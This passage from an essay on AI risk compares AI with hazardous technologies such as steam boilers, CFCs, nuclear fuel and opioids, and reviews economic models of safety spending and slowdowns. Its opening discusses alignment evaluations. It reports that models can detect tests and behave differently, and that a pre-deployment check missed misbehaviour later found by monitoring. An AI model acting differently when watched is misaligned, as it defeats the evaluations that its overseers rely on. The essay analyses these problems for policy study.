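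High scores can also become a target. thezvi objects that all we know for sure is that Opus 5 has the highest scores on automated tests of alignment, not that it is Anthropic's most aligned model. Anthropic keeps the tools and scenarios of its audits out of training, which helps. But it also adjusts its training when it sees bad behaviour, so over several models it could still end up selecting for high test scores rather than alignment.

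The tests are more convincing when they compare models on a known fault, as in AISI's finding on sabotaged research, than when they are used to show that a rare fault is absent. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking the model for signs of misalignment. The check missed the most worrying behaviour, partly because the long working sessions where it appeared are hard to simulate. Anthropic discovered it only by monitoring real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. A developer can get that evidence only by giving the model real access before knowing how safe it is.

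## Earlier technologies whose hazard came from what made them useful

Steamboat owners in nineteenth-century America learned how safe their boats were mostly by running them with people aboard. The high-pressure steam that moved the boats also made their boilers dangerous. Several other technologies have had a hazard that came from the property people valued, and their histories show how often people managed to keep that property without the hazard.

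### High-pressure steam

Steam drives an engine by pushing on a piston, and it pushes equally hard on the walls of the boiler. Higher pressure gets more work from an engine of a given size, but it also makes a burst boiler more destructive. Steamboat owners could have made explosions milder by lowering the pressure, but their boats would have been slower.

Boilers became less likely to burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a draft paper by Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), estimates explosions per million person-miles on America's western rivers. Its annual estimates average 0.043 for 1825–32, 0.0087 for 1845–52 and 0.0023 for 1853–60. The rate had fallen by about 80% before 1852, when Congress passed the first boiler law that had a measurable effect, and it fell by about a further 74% afterwards.

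Much of the early progress in preventing steamboat boiler explosions came from small improvements by mechanics. Most explosions happened at or near docks. A steamboat kept its fires burning while docked, but its water pump ran off the main shaft and stopped with the engine. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. A new kind of pump, the "doctor", kept working at the dock. The federal government also paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that the water was turning into explosive hydrogen.

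An earlier law, passed in 1838, had no detectable effect. It required inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria, and boat owners paid the inspectors' fees. It also made an explosion evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to make it worthwhile. The 1852 law put inspectors on the government's payroll. Each year they filled every boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, so that a weak one would fail before it carried passengers. From 1853 to 1860, the actual rate was about 63% below what Langlois and colleagues projected from the earlier trend, though they acknowledge that something other than the law could have caused part of the drop.

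Factory boilers remained dangerous for longer. In 1881, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that 170 boilers had exploded in the United States the year before, killing 259 people. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives 159 explosions for the same year. It adds that typical pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, and that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s. About 100,000 were in service by 1890, so roughly one in 500 was exploding each year.

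In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted rules on pressure limits and parts, and in 1914 ASME published a national design code, which some manufacturers opposed. In 2001, boilers and other pressure vessels killed 12 people in the United States, according to FMLink's *Boiler and pressure vessel injuries increase sharply, says report*. The death rate per person was less than a hundredth of the 1880 rate, even though the 2001 count covers more kinds of equipment.

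Boilers endanger fewer people now partly because electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, so fewer people work beside a boiler. But large power stations now run boilers at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, at least 25 times the typical pressure in 1890. Engineers separated the hazard from the benefit by building stronger boilers, and customers got more of the high pressure they valued.

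AI developers would find it hard to copy the annual boiler test. A boiler that holds 165 pounds per square inch in a test is very likely to hold 110 on the river the next day, but a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. Earlier refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything.

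The chemical stability that made CFCs useful also means that a leaked molecule can survive for decades, long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks it apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from that light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring.

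Households wanted cold food and did not care whether the gas that cooled it was unreactive, so the hazard of CFCs could be removed without giving up refrigeration. Some of the first replacements contained hydrogen, which made them slightly less stable, so most of the gas broke down before it reached the stratosphere. Later ones contained no chlorine. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, and poorer ones followed by 2010. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

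The chlorine-free refrigerants that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. Some factories also broke the ban on CFCs. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell once the finding became public. These factories wanted cheap insulating foam and gained nothing from damaging the ozone layer, so they had no reason to continue once it became easier to make foam legally.

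### Fission and the hope of denatured fuel

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, and this chain reaction can heat a power station or drive a bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published by the US State Department in March 1946, concluded that peaceful and military work on atomic energy were "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course, and proposed a way to have nuclear power without an arms race.

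The committee unanimously rejected a plan to let each country run its own nuclear plants with inspection as the only safeguard. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors who knew as much as the people they were inspecting, and few good scientists would want the job. The inspectors' questions would also imply that the host country was cheating, and a country that suspected its neighbours would have a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

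Instead, the committee divided the field into safe and dangerous activities. It classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any of the main problems of making a weapon, such as obtaining uranium or producing material fit for a bomb, even if the other problems remained. An international agency would run all the dangerous activities. Safe activities were those that, with minimal supervision, could not contribute to a weapon whatever their operators intended. The clearest example was radioactive tracers in medicine and research. The committee also counted small research reactors as safe and, with more hesitation, power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel.

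Manufacturers denature industrial alcohol by adding a substance that makes it undrinkable but still useful as a solvent. The committee hoped to remove the hazard from nuclear fuel itself in a similar way, by adding another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. The mixture would still work in a reactor but would not make an effective bomb by the methods then known. Ordinary chemistry could not separate the mixture, because isotopes of an element behave alike chemically.

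Newspapers and the public made too much of denaturing. Within two weeks, the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe. They thought denaturing would help but could not remove the danger by itself. Reversing it would require a special plant, which would probably take between one and three years to build and use. If such a plant might already exist, however, it would be unwise to count on even one year. Denaturing would therefore have delayed the other side, for a time that depended on what it had already built. Leaving a skill out of an AI model may also delay misuse.

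The committee itself also noted that only dangerous plants could make the fuel for safe reactors, so every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. The agency would therefore have to keep control of about half of all nuclear power. In the terms of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the safe and dangerous reactors were complements.

The committee also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that nobody should trust an agency unable to redraw it. No agency ever got the chance to do so, because the Soviet Union rejected the revised version of the plan that the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

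### The search for a cleaner fuel cycle

Governments ended up with national plants under international inspection, which was close to what the committee had warned against. By the 1970s, some governments feared that the spread of nuclear power would also spread weapons. President Jimmy Carter proposed a study of whether a different fuel cycle, meaning the whole chain from uranium mine to waste store, would reduce that risk.

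The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation ran from October 1977 to February 1980, according to Skjoldebrand's paper of the same name. It involved 66 countries and five international organisations, and its working groups met 134 times. The participants agreed beforehand that it would be a technical analysis, not a negotiation, and that its results would not be binding.

The European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) reports that no nuclear fuel cycle was free of risk, though none was inherently incompatible with preventing the spread of weapons. New technical processes could make only a limited contribution to prevention. The Commission's summary ranks institutional measures, such as international storage of plutonium, as the most effective, followed by better inspection and then technical measures such as less enriched fuel. It adds that a government's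 decision to acquire nuclear weapons is essentially political, and that civilian nuclear power is neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to make them.

The Commission had a stake in this conclusion because it wanted European countries to stay free to reprocess used fuel. Reprocessing recovers plutonium and was what worried the Americans most. The conference's closing statement was blander. It said effective measures could reduce the danger without jeopardising energy supplies, almost word for word what the participants had declared at the start.

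About 30 countries now run nuclear power stations, and nine have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s. Treaties, inspections and alliances have separated nuclear power from nuclear weapons better than he expected, though far from completely. We can't tell how many of the other countries would have built weapons without monitoring.

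### Converting research reactors

Dilution has worked better for research reactors, which scientists use for neutrons rather than electricity. Many of them once ran on highly enriched uranium, which is usable in weapons. Engineers have been switching them to low-enriched uranium, which is less than 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Most of the rest is uranium-238, the denaturant.

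The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* announced in December 2025 that the United States had converted, or confirmed the shutdown of, 111 reactors worldwide since 1978. This total overstates how often conversion succeeded because it includes shutdowns, which remove the hazard but also end the reactor's supply of neutrons. Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money*, written before March 2018, counted 68 research reactors that had been converted.

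Converting a reactor to less enriched uranium is hard because its core has limited space. If the fuel's share of uranium-235 falls from 80% to 20%, the operator needs four times as much uranium to get the same amount of that isotope. Engineers have therefore developed denser fuels. The latest conversion, at Kyoto University, used a new alloy of uranium and molybdenum that maintains the reactor's performance. The conversion took teams from Japan, the United States, South Korea and France a decade.

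Most of the reactors still to be converted are the most demanding ones. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* lists several in the United States and Europe whose requirements no approved low-enriched fuel can meet. Physics Today reported that the last of six American conversions was due in 2032, more than half a century after the programme began. The expensive conversions have come last, as on an abatement cost curve, though new fuels keep making them easier.

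### The dispute over higher-assay fuel

The 20% limit is in dispute. Most power stations use fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, but several companies want to build smaller reactors that run on high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains 5% to 20%. In June 2024, R. Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman and three colleagues argued in *Science* that HALEU was a greater weapons risk than governments and industry had admitted, and that commercial fuel should have a much lower limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, where Lyman works, described this assessment of the risk as contradicting a widely held assumption (*Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel*, 2024).

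The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents nuclear professionals, replied in an open letter that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. It argued that making a weapon from HALEU would be highly complex and, with some types of fuel, impossible. The society also objected to the United States changing the limit by itself, since countries had agreed on the existing one together.

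The society's record of 60 safe years comes from research reactors, which use little fuel compared with a fleet of power stations. The 1946 committee's criterion for a safe installation required the material to be both denatured and too small in quantity for a bomb. In *Science*, Kemp and colleagues in effect asked whether uranium at 20% enrichment still counts as denatured. A shift to power stations would relax the limit on quantity.

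The form of the fuel may also matter. Forsberg and Kadak (2025), in *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels*, studied a design that seals the uranium inside coated particles. They concluded that this fuel, when fresh, needs no more security than ordinary power-station fuel, and they doubt anyone could make a weapon from HALEU at all.

Outsiders can't settle the question because much of the evidence, including most of the NNSA's own evaluations, is classified. Both sides asked for an official assessment, and in January 2025 the NNSA said it was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy has awarded two companies $1.8 billion to build HALEU production capacity, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. Every reactor designed around the fuel will make it more expensive to lower the limit later.

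### Fertiliser and explosives

Ammonium nitrate works as a fertilizer because it contains nitrogen in a form plants can absorb. It also releases oxygen when it breaks down, so mining companies buy it as an ingredient of explosives. In 1995, a man used it to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. In 2020, a badly stored stockpile exploded in Beirut's port and killed more than 200 people.

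Manufacturers can dilute ammonium nitrate fertiliser with ground limestone, which makes an accidental explosion much less likely and does little harm to the crop. Dilution has done less to prevent deliberate bombings. Afghanistan banned the concentrated fertiliser in 2010, but insurgents continued to make bombs with the diluted kind, which smugglers brought in from Pakistan.

Governments have therefore also separated the harm from the benefit by restricting who can buy ammonium nitrate. Since 2021, the European Union has barred the general public from buying it in concentrated form, while farmers still can. Many farmers could use urea instead, which also supplies nitrogen, but more of that nitrogen can escape into the air before the crop takes it up.

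A fix for accidents can make deliberate harm easier, as happened with explosives. Nitroglycerin was so sensitive that it killed many of the people who made or carried it. In 1867, Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, in which the liquid is soaked into a porous earth that makes it much safer to handle. Miners and railway builders kept nearly all the power they wanted and had fewer accidents. But dynamite was also easier for bombers to carry, and political groups in Europe and America were soon using it in attacks.

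### Opioids

Opioids relieve pain mainly by acting on a receptor in the nervous system. The same receptor is responsible for much of their euphoria and dependence, and for the slowed breathing that kills people who overdose. Chemists have spent more than a century trying to get the pain relief without these other effects.

Bayer began selling heroin in 1898 as a cough medicine, and its promoters claimed it was less addictive than morphine. The claim spread before anyone had watched enough patients for long enough to test it. Heroin turned out to be highly addictive, and the United States banned its manufacture in 1924.

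OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma launched in 1996, released the opioid oxycodone over many hours. Users found that they could crush the pill and get the whole dose at once. In 2010, Purdue introduced a version that was much harder to crush. In theory, this made the drug harder to misuse without making it less useful, since a patient who swallowed the pill whole would notice little difference.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), by Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula, compares American states where many people had misused OxyContin before 2010 with states where few had. Misuse of OxyContin fell most in the states where it had been common, as Purdue had intended when it designed the new pill. But heroin deaths also rose much faster in those states, and the paper attributes a substantial share of the national increase after 2010 to the new pill.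 It finds no clear evidence that the new pill reduced overdose deaths overall.

The reformulation changed OxyContin but not the demand for opioids, so users could switch to other opioids, much as users of a restricted AI model can switch to an open-weight one. One difference is that OxyContin's users were switching to a more dangerous product.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved suzetrigine, a partial substitute for opioids, for moderate to severe acute pain. It blocks a channel that carries pain signals in nerves outside the brain, so there is little reason to expect it to be addictive. In two large trials after surgery, it worked better than a placebo. It did about as well as a common opioid combination in one trial and somewhat worse in the other. Its approval does not cover chronic pain, and in an earlier trial on sciatica, patients improved about as much on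 a placebo as on the drug. It leaves much of the demand unmet, like the substitute in the worked example that could replace only half of AI use.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form. Researchers value mirror-image molecules as possible drugs because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. A whole bacterium made of such molecules might resist attack for the same reason. Immune systems might fail to detect it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to infect or eat it.

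In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the work. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself. They wanted research on mirror-image molecules, including drugs, to continue because those molecules can't reproduce. Most of the expected benefit would therefore remain without the organism.

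Nobody can yet measure how well this has worked. The group thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so no company was selling one and no patient depended on one. Giving up a general AI system that millions of people already pay for would be much harder.

### What the successes had in common

| Case | Valued property | Hazard | Attempt to separate them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
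| Steam | Pressure | Explosions | Stronger boilers, tests, design codes | US deaths per person down by more than 99% since 1880 |
| CFCs | Stability | Ozone loss | Other refrigerants | Production almost ended, ozone recovering |
| Research reactors | Dense source of neutrons | Theft of weapons-usable fuel | Low-enriched fuel | 111 converted or closed, the hardest remain |
| Nuclear power | Chain reaction | Spread of weapons | Treaties, inspection, less enriched fuel | About 30 countries with power stations, nine with weapons |
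| Ammonium nitrate | Nitrogen and oxygen content | Accidents and bombs | Dilution, limits on sale | Partial, better against accidents |
| Opioids | Pain relief | Addiction and overdose | New drugs, harder pills | Long failure, then a partial substitute |
| Mirror life | Resistance to breakdown | Uncontrolled spread | A proposal not to build it | Too early to tell |

Safer substitutes worked best where the technology had a narrow purpose. A refrigerator has to keep food cold, whichever gas is in its pipes, and a research reactor has to supply neutrons. Pain relief covers more varied needs, including a broken leg, a bad back and terminal cancer, and suzetrigine is approved for only some of them. A company that buys a general AI system often can't say in advance what it will want the system to do, which makes an equivalent product much harder to specify.

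Visible failures also helped. In April 1838, the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed its first boiler law that year. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought that single disasters close to home moved legislators more than total losses did. Ozone loss was invisible, but scientists' measurements of it had a similar effect. Engineers converted research reactors without waiting for someone to make a bomb from stolen fuel, so a visible failure was not essential. Nor was visibility sufficient, since opioid deaths kept rising for years even though they were visible.

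The clearest difference between these technologies is whether anyone wanted the hazard. Nobody profits from a burst boiler, so a boiler that passes its test stays safe until it wears out or someone misuses it. But some buyers of fertiliser want an explosion, and some buyers of painkillers want the euphoria, so they look for a way round each fix. Research reactors are a partial exception, because thieves and hostile governments want weapons-usable fuel. Converting the reactors to other fuel still works because the weapons-usable fuel sits at a limited number of guarded sites. Once it has been removed, a thief could not use what remains without a large plant to process it.

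By this standard, an AI system's factual errors are more like boiler explosions, and its hacking skill is more like fertiliser. Misalignment is harder to classify. No honest user wants it, just as nobody wanted boilers to explode, but a model that can recognise a test or get past a barrier poses some of the same problems as an adversary.

These seven cases are weak statistical evidence. They are included because their hazards seemed to come from a valued property and because someone kept records, and both criteria could bias the result. Hazards that engineers removed quickly have left little trace, as have technologies that people abandoned early. Common features are also easy to find once the outcomes are known. Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, so seven cases can't show which feature matters, especially when two of them involve fission. In a fairer test, people who didn't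 know the outcomes would score a list of technologies compiled without regard to how they turned out.

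## What inseparable risk does to the case for safety spending

People can make AI safer in three ways. Research can make a risk more separable from the benefit, as engineers did over decades by developing denser fuel for research reactors. Safeguards, such as safety classifiers and human checks, reduce risk as far as today's methods allow, as yearly boiler tests did for steamboats. Restraint means building or using less AI and giving up the benefits, much as the biologists who feared mirror bacteria proposed not to make them.

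Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers as trading safety against usefulness and being willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness. In those terms, research improves the whole trade-off, so a developer can get more safety from an equally useful system, while safeguards and restraint mostly leave the trade-off as it is.

If a risk is inseparable, extra safeguards achieve little, and society has to choose between restraint and living with the danger. Research into a clean substitute may still be worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, a substitute saved 72.25 when society wanted to remove all the risk, so even a 10% chance of finding one would be worth about 7.

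### What removing the risk is worth

American government agencies typically value saving a life at about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies that figure to human extinction. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount. None of these figures includes the value of future generations' lives.

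The 5% is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, and money may not be able to do that. Jones's model therefore splits the risk in two:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, *x* is spending, and φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, which makes φ the model's measure of separability. The effectiveness parameter α sets how quickly spending removes that share. Jones chooses α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on removing it. Spending reduces consumption but not AI's benefits, so the model does not include restraint.

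In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best policy was to spend at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of them. In 33%, it was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

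These results look too high on the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to include the cost of only one year's spending but the benefit of all ten years'. If we count all ten years of cost, the best policy in the baseline is to spend nothing.

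The case for heavy spending is restored if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The last column of the table uses a 5% risk, all ten years of cost and his baseline figures for everything else.

| Share of risk that money can remove | Jones's best spending, 1% risk | Risk left after that spending | Recalculated best spending, 5% risk |
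|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.8% of GDP | 0.39% | About 13% of GDP |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% | About 8% of GDP |
| 20% | 5.9% of GDP | 0.93% | Nothing |

Both versions imply that society should spend less on safeguards when less of the risk is separable, even though the danger is the same or worse. A small safety budget could therefore reflect either complacency or a belief that money can't help.

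A simpler test doesn't require the model. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. The spending would have to remove about a twelfth of the total risk if that risk is 1%, but less than a hundredth if it is 10%.

### When growth and danger come from the same use

In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that the progress may bring both faster growth and extinction. The risk is inseparable from the growth, so the only way to reduce it is to use less AI.

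A stripped-down version shows how to choose. Suppose society runs AI for *T* years and then stops for good. Consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and each year brings a chance δ that everyone dies. Let *u*(*c*) be the wellbeing from a year of life at consumption *c*. Ignoring the years along the way, society wants to maximise its chance of surviving multiplied by the wellbeing it ends up with:

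e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* = e^(*gT*)

Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction *g*, which adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to wellbeing, where *u*′ is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. It also puts all of *u*(*c*) at risk with probability δ. Society should stop when the gain and the expected loss are equal, which means

*g*/δ = *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*))

The right-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar benefits them less.

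Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year (*g*) with a 1% annual risk of extinction (δ), and a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, a year of life will be worth 6 + 0.1*T* years of consumption after *T* years. This reaches *g*/δ, which is 10, after 40 years, and society should stop then. There would be a 33% chance that humanity had gone extinct by that point, and if it had survived, people would be 55 times as rich. If the annual risk were 2%, *g*/δ would be 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should never start.

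The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, θ, which is 1 in the example above. When θ is above 1, money can bring only a limited amount of wellbeing. With θ at 2 and the other numbers unchanged, society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a total risk of about 4%.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) get even more extreme results when the whole risk comes at once. They compare an economy growing 1.75% a year without transformative AI with one growing 30% a year under AI control, and discount future wellbeing by 3% a year. A planner acting for everyone would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction if θ is 1, but only 0.28% if θ is 1.5 and about 0.001% if θ is 2.

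Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1 because most estimates of individuals' risk aversion exceed 1. But those estimates come from decisions about money, and they warn that nobody knows whether the same values describe how people should weigh extinction. Two people who agreed on all the facts about AI could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used a θ of 1 and the other used 1.5.

Risk aversion matters less if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Relatively large risks can then be worth taking, which Jones describes as a surprising finding of his earlier paper. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and AI would double that to 80. If we count every year equally and ignore income, they should accept any chance of extinction below one half, since an even chance of 80 years averages out to the 40 they already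 have.

This calculation counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, so someone who cares about them should accept far less risk. It also assumes that only the dangerous kind of AI could provide the longer lives. If narrow tools such as AlphaFold could produce most of the new medicine, people could have most of the extra years without accepting the risk of extinction.

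Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to avoid the danger. With θ at 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This calculation reverses the separability assumption, since the payment buys all of AI's growth with none of the risk. The figure is therefore the most that complete safety could be worth to the planner. It does not show how much safety a given budget would buy.

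In another of their scenarios, the danger rises with consumption and the AI in charge does nothing to reduce it. Extinction is then eventually certain, and with θ at 1.5 the planner never builds the AI. They contrast this with a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people can buy "safety goods". As people grow richer, they spend more on safety, and the risk rises and then falls. Whether growth eventually makes people safer depends on whether spending can reduce the danger that growth creates.

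### Buying time

Restraint can also be temporary. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) studies how quickly different sectors should adopt a technology that might cause disasters. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A fast-improving technology offers most of its benefits later, so waiting to learn whether it is safe gives up relatively little, while using it in the meantime risks greater damage. Although the harm is inseparable from productivity within a sector, society can start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

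The value of waiting comes from being able to change course. Suppose there is an even chance that expanding AI brings a benefit of 100 or an irreversible harm of 60. Going ahead now is worth 20 on average. If waiting a year would reveal which outcome to expect but reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth 45 on average, because society would go ahead only in the good case.

But people also learn about a technology by using it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning. The regulator doesn't know what the AI company knows, and the company doesn't bear all the harm. They show that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can expand in each period and changes as evidence comes in. A company that goes slower than the limit does so because it may soon learn something bad, and its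 caution helps everybody else too.

In the main model, nothing can make a dangerous technology safe, so the only benefit of the speed limit is information. An extension allows harms to become manageable over time, but no faster when the technology is in wider use. The risk is then partly separable, and going slowly also gives more time to separate it.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how much time that would take. A company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The danger of losing control of AI in any month is

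λ = (*h* + *kv*)e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger of running a model of a given capability, *kv* is the danger of advancing to better models at speed *v*, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to *S* halves the danger without making the model any less capable. This makes the risk separable at the level of the mechanism, but nobody knows how much knowledge a month of safety research produces.

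Gan's numbers follow the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. In the scenario, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that can do all software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to cap the monthly danger at about 5% without delaying any milestone by more than a year. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so the research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That takes at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. If safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, it takes 34 months, and the regulator can't meet both limits.

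The cheapest schedule Gan considers starts with seven and a half months of nothing but safety research, after which the company follows its original path with that delay. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years, though they lose about half of the value over the first two, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. If a regulator has to allow for safety research being only 69% as productive as assumed, it must require more of it, which raises the five-year loss to about 13%.

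Slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe. If safety research produces nothing, a permanent limit on research computing raises that risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. Under the same assumption, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points. The company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. Gan warns that this benefit could disappear if rushing makes each step more dangerous.

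### When developers push safer systems harder

Safety research may also change how developers and customers behave. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets companies align many AI systems without losing much performance. Every company learns about it, yet several years later the systems they deploy may be just as risky as before.

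Companies care about performance as well as safety, so when safety becomes easier to achieve, a company can keep its old level of risk and use the gain to improve performance. Suppose a company will accept a 2% chance of disaster from a new model, and each step up in capability doubles that chance. If research halves the risk at every level of capability, the company can build a model one step more capable at the same 2% risk.

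*Notes on risk compensation*, a forum essay, distinguishes crowding out, in which a laboratory does less safety work of its own because outsiders are doing more, from risk compensation, in which a laboratory pushes capability further because safety has improved. A grant for outside safety research could lead to either.

Halving the risk of each use lowers total risk as long as use less than doubles, which will often be the case. In the earlier worked example, with a charge of 10 for each unit of risk, halving the risk per use would raise use only from 0.8 to 0.9, because people were already using most of the AI they wanted. Total risk would fall from 3.2 to 1.8. Developers, however, have no similar limit on how capable they want their models to be.

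The rebound can be large enough to raise total risk even when society makes the best choice for itself. The table repeats the calculation of how long to run AI, with 10% growth and a lower annual risk of extinction.

| Annual risk | Years of AI, θ = 1 | Total risk, θ = 1 | Years of AI, θ = 2 | Total risk, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
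| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |

With θ at 1, making AI safer always raises total risk in this example, because people use it for so much longer. With θ at 2, halving the annual risk raises total risk slightly, but cutting the annual risk by 90% lowers the total. People in the example accept more danger in return for much more wealth, so they aren't making a mistake. It would be different if a company made the choice, because strangers would bear most of the risk.

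Competition makes developers more likely to use up the gain from safety research. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both. How far they cut corners on safety depends on how their technical knowledge compares, how much performance they must give up for safety, and how hostile they are to each other. Of these, safety research changes only how much performance they must give up.

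So safety research fails to lower total risk when developers push capability far enough to cancel the gain and nobody stops them. A limit on capability would preserve the gain, but a limit on risk would preserve only part of it, because in Gan's scenario better safety research lets the company move faster until risk reaches the limit again. Raising the price of computing power might also help. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that doing so makes AI safer overall if the alignment tax (the cost of safety) climbs quickly as performance improves.

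Rebound matters only when a fix leaves some risk in each use. If the fix removed all of it, using the system more would add no danger.

### Actual spending and the 2026 pauses

Actual safety spending appears to be tiny compared with the sums in these models, but the figures are old. In April 2026, Growiec and Prettner relied on an estimate of about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and a count of about 400 people working on alignment in 2022, though they expect the number of people has risen since. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about half of what companies invested in data centres worldwide in 2025. Even if safety spending had grown a hundredfold since 2020, to $5 billion, it would be less than 2% of that $290 billion.

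Any total for safety spending also depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could record the cost as safety or as product development. The computing power that safety classifiers use and the sales lost to false alarms are also costs of safeguards, but a survey of research grants would not include either.

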